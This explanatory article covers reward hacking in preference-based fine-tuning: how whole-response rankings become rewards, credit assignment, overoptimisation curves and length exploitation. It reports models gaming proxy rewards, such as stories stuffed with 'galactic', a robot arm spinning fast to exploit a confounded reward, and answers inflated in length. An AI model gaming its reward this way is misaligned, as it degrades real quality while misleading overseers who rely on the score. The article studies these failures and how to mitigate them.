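# Reward hacking in preference-based fine-tuning: why rankings of whole responses give weak credit signals

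## How a ranking of whole responses becomes a training signal

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. People compare the model's responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to write the sort they preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022. It suits tasks where people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one, and it shapes much of the tone and manner of chat assistants.

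Preference-based fine-tuning has a well-known failure called reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without writing better answers. One suspected cause is the lack of detail in the labels. When a rater compares two answers of several hundred words, the label records which one won but not which fact or phrase decided it. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem this missing detail causes. Tracing how a rater's choice changes the model makes that disagreement easier to follow.

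### From a click to a reward model

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale and how to slow it down. The model writes two answers. Answer A is 240 tokens (words and word fragments) long. It opens warmly and explains clearly that the starch in the crumb recrystallises. Near the end, it wrongly advises keeping the loaf in the fridge, where bread stales faster. Answer B is shorter, less warm and free of mistakes. A rater reads both, finds A more helpful and chooses it. The dataset gains one response-level label: the prompt, the two texts, and the fact that A won.

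OpenAI collected many such labels at once for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also marked faults such as hallucination (made-up information), but each mark applied to the whole response, and the training formula used only the rankings.

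No team of raters could judge every response that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses in their place. It usually starts as a copy of the language model. Developers then replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a common design in which that number comes from the network's internal state at the final token, after it has processed the whole response.

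A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the clicks:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 69%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score would change no prediction. The InstructGPT team therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that answers written by the contractors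 averaged zero.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by minimising a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss on the bread pair is about 0.37. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the loss would have been about 1.17. Each training step therefore raises r(A) and lowers r(B), with smaller changes as the predicted probability approaches 1. The formula includes only the scores, not what the answers say about starch or fridges, so the reward model can learn which features of a text tend to win only by fitting many comparisons at once. If raters often like warm openings and seldom catch bad storage advice, the scores will depend more on the openings than on whether the advice is right.

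### From a score to individual tokens

The language model under training is, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the policy: for any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. Write π(y) for the probability that it gives response y to the prompt, and π₀(y) for the probability before this stage of training began. The standard objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

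The expectation runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the constant β sets the price of moving. In practice the penalty comes off the reward of each sampled response:

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this formula in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They explained that the penalty keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still meaningful. In their style experiments, they asked raters to judge style alone, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value, which amounts to giving the policy a KL budget.

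The remaining step is to turn R(y) into a change in the model's parameters. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

log π(y) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + … + log π(token T)

The expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible responses. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), training can estimate the slope of the expected reward by sampling responses and averaging this quantity, the policy gradient:

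R(y) × [∇log π(token 1) + ∇log π(token 2) + … + ∇log π(token T)]

Each ∇log π term is the direction to adjust the parameters to make one token more likely at its position. These gradients differ from token to token, but R(y) is outside the bracket, so it multiplies all of them. If the policy writes a new answer about bread that contains a good explanation and the bad tip about the fridge, and the reward model scores the answer highly, the update reinforces the tip with the same multiplier as the explanation.

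The penalty can be split by token, because the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) is a sum over tokens, and the InstructGPT team applied it that way. The token-level part of the signal therefore measures only distance from the old model, while human preferences enter as a single score for the whole response.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Developers rarely use the plain policy gradient. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, limits how far one update can move the policy. It also trains a value network, which estimates at every token how much reward the response will have earned by the end. A token's multiplier then roughly reflects whether things turned out better after it than the value network had predicted. The multipliers therefore vary along the response, so treating them as one number for every token is only an approximation. But the value network learns from the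 same scores of complete responses, so while it can distribute the reward better across tokens, it adds no human judgement about which passage was good.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage of a response = its reward − the mean reward of its group

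The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves that step out and samples 16 responses per prompt.

A group of four answers is enough to show how credit can be misassigned. Suppose four answers about bread score 1.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. The mean is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.8, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.7. If the fridge tip appears in the best and the worst answer, the two updates to it roughly cancel. If it appears in the two best, because the policy tends to add it to long and friendly answers, both updates make it more common. Working out which parts of a response caused its reward is the problem of credit assignment, and with response-level scores the only way to solve it is to average over many samples. Averaging removes coincidences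 but not a habit that reliably accompanies what the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels with no separate reward model. It starts from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that best meets the objective above is

πopt(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps from there. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(πopt(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula makes Z cancel, because both answers respond to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, here with A as the preferred answer:

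loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported results as good as PPO's or better with almost no tuning, but left open how overoptimisation would show up without an explicit reward model. DPO assigns credit no more finely, because each step pushes the probability of every token in A up and every token in B down, with one weight for the pair. In the bread example, DPO directly reinforces the fridge tip in A and pushes down the correct advice in B.

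### From short clips to whole answers

People once judged much smaller units than whole responses. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Their reward model scored every time step, and they used the Bradley–Terry formula to compare the sums of those scores over the two clips. The human label was still a single choice, but it covered only a second or two of behaviour, and the policy received a reward at each step.

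Christiano and colleagues chose clip length as a compromise. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Single frames worked badly on the robot tasks, where they would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips. The team found longer clips "significantly more helpful *per clip*, and significantly less helpful *per frame*". Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the team looked for the shortest clip at which viewing time grew in proportion to length. If text behaves like video here, a comparison of two long answers provides more information than a comparison of two sentences, but less for each word the rater reads.

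Work on language settled on comparing complete texts, which were short at first. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four continuations of up to 24 tokens, or of four summaries of up to 75. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a target length under 48 tokens. They noted that their reward model scored only entire summaries and gave no reward at intermediate steps. This was a change from the robot experiments, though perhaps a small one for summaries this short.

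InstructGPT extended the same arrangement to many kinds of requests, from brainstorming to stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the setting as a bandit environment, meaning a problem with a single decision. The model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. The unit that receives a single reward has since grown. In one experiment, Baldo and colleagues had the policy hold a conversation of up to four replies with a simulated patient, averaged the scores of the replies, and applied the same advantage to every token in all of them.

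### Where preference rewards are used in 2026

Preference rewards no longer dominate this stage of training. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as the standard in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer or run tests. For tasks that no program can check, many developers now use rubric rewards, in which a language model grades each response against written criteria. Preference reward models are still used mainly in open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where quality is hard to verify and the criteria for it are hard to write down in full.

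Preferences are often one training signal among several. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek's R1 model combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. It is hard to say how much weight the leading American companies give to preferences today, because they do not publish their full training recipes.

A verifiable reward is normally just as coarse as a preference model's score. A program that passes its tests receives a single reward, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token, including those in any clumsy detour. Yet according to Baldo and colleagues, verifiable rewards allow much longer optimisation than preference models do. Coarse credit alone can hardly explain that difference, although checkable tasks also differ from open-ended ones in other ways.

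### Reward hacking and its proposed explanations

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. The quality people want is called the gold reward. Nobody can observe it directly, so experimenters estimate it with, for example, a larger reward model, an independent benchmark or fresh human judgements.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 12,414 story prompts, using a reward model that other researchers had fitted to human preferences between stories. The proxy reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

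The policy there was reward hacking, which means it raised the proxy reward in ways that did not improve the stories or made them worse. Overoptimisation is the stretch of training after the peak, when the proxy reward kept rising but the benchmark score fell. A benchmark is an imperfect measure of good fiction, but the same decline appears when people judge the output. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries against an early reward model to varying degrees and asked their labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until higher scores went with lower human preference and the samples filled up with the same garbled phrases, such as "pls halp".

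Researchers have offered four explanations for reward hacking, and all four can be true at once. The first is that a label on a whole response reinforces everything in it, so useless or harmful habits spread along with good ones. If so, span-level feedback, which marks particular passages as good or bad, ought to help. The second is that the reward model has seen too few comparisons to score unfamiliar text reliably, and the policy learns to exploit its errors. The resulting curves are regular enough for researchers to fit scaling laws to them. The third is that raters may prefer answers that are confident, long or agreeable to answers that are right, so even a perfect prediction of their choices would reward the wrong things. The fourth and most general is Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. On this view, any imperfect reward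 fails under enough optimisation, however fine its labels and however careful its raters.

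## The view that the label is too coarse

The two answers about stale bread differ in length, tone, explanation and storage advice, but the rater's choice between them carries at most one bit of information. Many researchers see this lack of information as one cause of reward hacking. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), hacking often arises because developers compress a complex target into a signal that cannot represent it, so optimisation can exploit "shallow but reward-relevant correlates".

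Coarse labels cause different problems in two stages of training. When the reward model learns from the labels, it can learn to favor a feature that merely accompanies good answers. Its scores are then wrong in a consistent direction, which is bias. When the policy learns from the scores, applying one number to every token mainly adds variance. Single updates vary widely, but their average still points in the right direction. More data of the same kind reduces the variance but not the bias.

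### Which difference earned the preference

The clearest statement of the argument comes from work on models that describe images. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

difference = preferred behaviour + shallow bias + linguistic noise

The preferred behaviour is what the rater valued, such as an accurate description. Shallow bias is any feature that happens to accompany it in the data, such as particular words that winning responses use more often. Linguistic noise is variation in how the same thing is phrased. Yu and colleagues argue that a model that fits the shallow bias will reward hack. The noise does not mislead the model, but it increases the number of labels that training needs.

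Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can fit all the labels perfectly by scoring redness, and more labels of the same kind would not correct it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters and the reward model is flexible enough, ideal training recovers their preferences for the kinds of pairs that occur in the data. In the robot example,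 this result does not cover a small red box next to a large blue one, because the data contain no such pair.

An error of this sort can stay hidden until a policy optimises against it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each of several simulated robot tasks, so they could check what the reward model had learned. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin very fast, because speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Performance improved drastically when they removed irrelevant features, such as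 joint speeds, from the reward model's input, which is close to a direct demonstration that the model had misplaced credit.

Another of their tasks fits the theory less well. A robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and the reward model relied on a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. But in most of the training runs the spoon approached from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction without limit, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. If an annotator had given the spoon's position as the reason for each choice, this would only have confirmed the feature the model was already using. Finer labels on the same runs would not have supplied the missing examples of a spoon behind the head.

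Hwang and colleagues tested whether giving reasons for preference labels can remove the bias. In each task, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and that cube was always the same colour during training. At test time they swapped the colours. A standard reward model, trained on 1,000 comparisons for each of two tasks, then chose correctly in 60% of pairs on the picking task. They then added a short reason to each label ("the cube is larger") and trained the model to predict each preference using only the part of its internal representation that aligned with the reason. Accuracy rose to 82%, and to 91% with 2,000 comparisons per task, whereas the standard model improved only marginally with more data. With reasons on a quarter of the labels, accuracy was 78%.

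This is good evidence that missing information, rather than a shortage of labels, can be the bottleneck. But the setting was designed to show this effect. A program wrote the reasons, which were always true, and colour matched size perfectly within each task. A simpler method that used the same reasons as an additional training target reached only 62%, so the gain depended heavily on how the model used them.

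In real text, tone and accuracy are rarely so perfectly confounded. Some curt answers win comparisons and some warm ones lose, which gives a reward model a chance to separate tone from accuracy. But the same kind of risk remains. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes length and style as features that can raise a learned reward without affecting the quality of the answer.

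One way to reduce the risk is to control what differs within a pair. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, so that the winner kept much of the loser's text. In a control dataset, the same model wrote the winning answers from scratch. They trained Llama on about 32,000 pairs of each kind. With the training formula that suited the revisions best, the revised pairs raised Llama's score on a benchmark of hard questions by up to 7.65 points, while the control pairs lowered it by at least 1.7 points.

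Under ordinary DPO, however, training on the revised pairs raised the score by at most 0.55 points. Training on pairs of the small model's own answers, which GPT-4 Turbo had only ranked, raised it by up to 4 points. The ranked pairs also led to better results on a second benchmark. So isolating the relevant difference can help a lot, but not with every training formula.

### An example with twenty sentences

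Even when no feature is confounded with another, the other differences between the two answers in a pair act as noise. To see how much, suppose the quality of an answer is the sum of the scores of its 20 sentences, and each sentence's score varies independently from answer to answer with a variance of 1. Raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the two totals. One sentence in each answer gives the storage advice, and it scores exactly 1 point higher in answer A than in answer B.

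If the two answers are otherwise identical, A wins with probability σ(1), or 73.1%. If the other 19 sentences also differ, each adds a random difference with a variance of 2, because both answers vary. The gap between the totals then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 38, or a standard deviation of about 6.2. Averaging σ(gap) over that distribution gives A a 56.2% chance of winning.

Now suppose a researcher wants to show that better storage advice wins more than half the time. At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the standard approximation for the number of labels is

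n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the chance that A wins. With p = 73.1% the researcher needs about 35 labels, and with p = 56.2% about 510. The other 19 sentences have raised the cost by a factor of nearly 15. This agrees with the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, who show that the number of labels needed depends partly on the margin of preference between the responses in a pair.

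The comparison is a little unfair to whole-answer labels, though, because the 35 labels concern only the storage advice. Testing 20 sentences one at a time would take about 700 labels. The 510 whole-answer labels also contain information about the other 19 sentences, and a reward model can learn about all of them together. Designers of experiments often vary many factors at once for the same reason. Coarse labels are least efficient when one feature matters much more than the rest, or when the rater could have commented on many sentences in a single reading.

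The example also depends on storage advice varying independently of an answer's other qualities. Suppose answers with better storage advice tend to lose a point on friendliness. They would then win half the time, and a reward model that did not account for friendliness would give storage advice no weight. Collecting 5,000 labels would make this wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

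### One score for every token

Even when the scores are right, they can be spread too crudely over the response. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a database query with one wrong column. The credit the response earns from other rewards outweighs the penalty for that error. Every token shares the resulting advantage, so the update makes the whole query more likely, including the wrong column.

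This looks like a way to teach mistakes, but the outcome depends on the average over many samples. Hold fixed the prompt and everything the policy has written so far. Let Q(a) be the average final reward if the next token is a. The expected update from the choice of that token is

Σ π(a) × Q(a) × ∇log π(a) = Σ Q(a) × ∇π(a)

with the sum running over all possible tokens. If the choice makes no difference to the reward, Q(a) is the same number for every token and moves outside the sum. What remains inside is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A neutral token therefore gets a push up in some samples and a push down in others, with no tendency either way. If the right column earns more on average than the wrong one, Q(a) differs between them and the expected update favours the right column, however many irrelevant tokens share the score.

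To be neutral, a token must have no effect at all on the response's score, including through whatever the policy writes next. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from its Spinning Up course, proves the zero result for rewards that come before an action and explains that the same proof fails for rewards that come after it, because the action may have influenced them. A response-level score comes after every token, so the proof does not cover it.

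Giving every token the same score makes the updates noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into a part due to its own contribution and a part due to every other token's, which it labels "aliased credit (noise)". In a long response the second part can be far larger. *BoostAPR* (2026), on automated program repair, derives a variance that grows in proportion to the length of the response. If 20 tokens in a 100-token patch are edits, dividing the reward perfectly would cut the variance to a fifth, so training would need about a fifth as many samples for equally precise updates. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the plain policy gradient was too noisy for a model to learn efficiently where to divide text into tokens.

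Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, in effect ran a controlled test of this stage. They trained GPT-2 to continue provocative prompts without toxic language, and took the reward from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. One version of the policy received a single score for the finished text, while the other received a score after each sentence, equal to the change in toxicity that the sentence caused. Apart from a constant, these changes add up to the score for the whole text, so the two versions differed only in where the reward arrived.

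Toxicity fell much faster with sentence scores, from 0.192 to 0.081, against 0.130 with whole-text scores, and the text stayed more fluent. Placing the same reward more precisely made optimisation more efficient. But the experiment used Perspective both to supply the reward and to measure the final toxicity, so it could not show whether either policy was exploiting the detector's mistakes. A policy that raises a flawed proxy faster may just overoptimise it sooner.

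Coarse credit mainly adds variance, but that is not its only effect. PPO and GRPO clip large updates, and clipping can affect increases and decreases in probability differently. Random rewards should teach a policy nothing on average, yet some experiments found that they improved a model's performance in mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute in which some researchers attribute the improvement to clipping, while others found no consistent gain and blame flaws in the evaluation.

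The other complication is that when a fridge tip usually appears in friendly answers, it becomes more common as they do, however many samples training averages over. Methods that redistribute a score over tokens would not prevent this. If the tip doesn't affect the reward model's score, these methods have no penalty to assign to it, so someone has to mark the advice as wrong.

### Experiments with finer labels

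Wu and colleagues also compared two kinds of human label for answers to ambiguous factual questions. For each question, workers either ranked four answers or marked the errors in one (irrelevant or repetitive passages, factual mistakes and missing information). Either task took about six minutes per question. The team then trained one reward model on the rankings and three on the marked errors.

The reward model trained on rankings predicted 57.2% of comparisons correctly, not far above guessing, while the one for missing information reached 70.9%. Both labels judge the whole answer, so the improvement must have come from asking a narrower question, not from marking passages.

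The policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of every type than the policy trained on rankings. The ranking-trained policy had fewer factual errors than the model it started from but more irrelevance and repetition, as one would expect if an overall preference lets minor faults through. When evaluators compared overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the error-trained policy 61 times and the ranking-trained policy 49 times, and called the rest ties. That difference could easily arise by chance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites this work as proof that "localized feedback substantially improves alignment over sequence-level rewards", but "substantially" is too strong for the result on overall quality.

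Finer rewards could be hacked too. When Wu and colleagues left out the reward for relevance, the policy copied long stretches of its source passages. Its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, its answers became about 75% longer, and their overlap with human-written answers fell. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against assuming that finer feedback is necessarily more reliable.

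Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct false statements in image descriptions, then paired each original with its corrected version. A model trained on 200 such corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranking labels. The ranking labels came from another team's dataset, so the two sets differed in more than their format.

Another comparison separates the effect of what the labels contain from the effect of how training distributes credit. Human graders found hallucinations in 74.7% of the original model's responses to 146 prompts. Preparatory training on image questions lowered this to 65.1%. Ordinary DPO on the corrections reached 57.5%, and a version that gave the corrected words five times the weight reached 55.5%, a difference of three responses. Most of the benefit of the corrections therefore came from the pairs themselves, which fits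 the idea that coarse labels do more harm through what they omit than through how training spreads the score.

The most direct comparison on text is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). In it, Llama 3.1 8B answered deliberately difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better of two answers. Llama rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each rewrite produced a preference pair that favored the newer version. The 277 annotated responses yielded 1,303 such edits.

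The annotators agreed only moderately when choosing between whole answers, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of overlap in their marks doesn't necessarily mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had to mark every fault and one person might well have endorsed another's marks. That is plausible, and Wu and colleagues similarly found that their workers seldom agreed on where an error began and ended but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one. Still, the dataset depends a good deal on who did the marking.

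The full procedure took only slightly longer than the choice alone (455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419), probably because careful reading takes up most of the time in both cases. The team then trained several versions of the model and had people compare the versions' answers to 40 new prompts.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
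| Rewritten answers to imitate, no pairs | – | 1377 |
| Choices between two sampled answers (A/B) | 277 | 1465 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between A/B choices and stepwise edits implies that the stepwise-edits model would win about 73% of direct comparisons. But the judges made only 263 comparisons across all seven models, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 81%. An automated judge with 138 prompts put the gap at 253 points with a much narrower interval, so the stepwise-edits model likely has some advantage.

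It is less clear whether finer labels caused the advantage. The team first trained all the edit-based models, but not the A/B model, to imitate the fully rewritten answers. Imitation alone did not help (Elo 1377), but it may have prepared the model to benefit from the pairs that followed. The edit-based models also used a different training formula, which the team selected on separate validation data.

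The result for full rewrites counts against the view that local credit is what matters. The original and rewritten answers differ in several places, so each pair is nearly as coarse as an ordinary ranking. Training on these pairs still gave a score of 1612, and the 22-point difference from the full set of stepwise edits is not statistically significant. Perhaps the annotators' comments mattered mostly because they led to better answers to learn from. In an A/B comparison, the winner is only the better of two attempts, and the training data doesn't include a version with the faults repaired.

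CH-Wang and colleagues worked with an 8-billion-parameter model and note that the method may not improve frontier models. They measured the quality of finished models, not reward hacking. To measure hacking, they would have had to continue training on each kind of label and check whether independent ratings peaked and then fell. Their closest observation is about stability. Ordinary DPO on the stepwise edits sometimes made the model degenerate catastrophically, even though every pair came from detailed human feedback.

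## The view that the reward model is a flawed proxy

Many researchers attribute reward hacking to the reward model rather than the labels. They think a ranking of whole responses contains less information than is ideal but enough to train on, and that hacking starts when the reward model learns the wrong thing from it. If they are right, a better reward model should allow longer and safer training on the same labels.

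### How a policy finds a reward model's mistakes

Some mistakes come from correlated features, like the redness of the large box in Hwang and colleagues' robot example. Others come from sparse coverage: if hardly any training pairs differ in their use of bold text, the labels barely constrain how the reward model scores it. A reward model can also extend a trend beyond the data that supported it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a dataset in which longer answers are always better. The reward model then keeps rewarding length past the point where it improves answers.

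A reward model's mistake can barely affect its test accuracy and still show up in most of the policy's answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a stock phrase that the reward model overrates by 3 points, and all answers otherwise score the same. Only about one test pair in 500 includes the phrase, so the mistake can lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The policy that best meets the standard training objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.5, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, and 29% of answers contain it, while with β = 0.3, 96% of answers do.

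PPO and GRPO approach that policy by sampling. An answer that happens to include the phrase scores above average, so the update makes the phrase more likely and later samples contain it more often. Nothing in the process distinguishes an overrated phrase from a real improvement.

### How quality rises and falls

Tracking real quality through many training runs would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

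They optimised with two methods, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but the chosen answers follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the policy's original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, and simple formulas fitted the curves well. The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, and two fitted constants, α and β. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.

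Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Under best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance at which the gold score peaks, or four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at the best of 32 answers, picking the best of about 60,000 would be no better than taking one at random. Under reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero only when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it at n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning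 formula less near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so small reductions in β have large effects. If α/β is 3, cutting β by a tenth nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the height of the peak by about a quarter.

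This is the best evidence for the flawed-proxy view. All these reward models learned from the same judgements on whole answers, so coarse labels alone don't determine how far training can safely go. But the gold model had the same architecture as the proxies and had also learned from rankings of whole answers, so its preferences were presumably easier to learn than a person's. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from another family and found that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

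Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers drifting away from the reward model's training data, since a proxy equal to the gold score plus well-behaved noise would produce disappointing gains but no decline. If so, it should help to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each and unchanged constants. The total gain is then

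k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to break down when the stages become very short.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran experiments with different KL penalties. At any given KL divergence, adding a penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. A higher penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but stopping training earlier would have had the same effect. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and that PPO already limits the size of each update.

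One reason for the result may be that KL divergence measures how far a policy moves but not in which direction. A KL penalty is as large for making a useless phrase more common as for making an equally rare correction more common. It can limit how much the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes, but it cannot steer the policy away from them.

### Length

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF depended on length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three datasets: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). Answers grew longer on all three datasets. On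 WebGPT, they grew from 100 tokens to 230.

Longer answers can be more informative, so an increase in length during training is weak evidence that the reward model is flawed. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, improvement at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward. Few answers from before and after training were similar in length. A run with a higher KL penalty had more that were, and the share was still only 15%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

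They then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. OpenAI models, used in place of human judges, compared the resulting answers with those of the model before PPO.

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
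| PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

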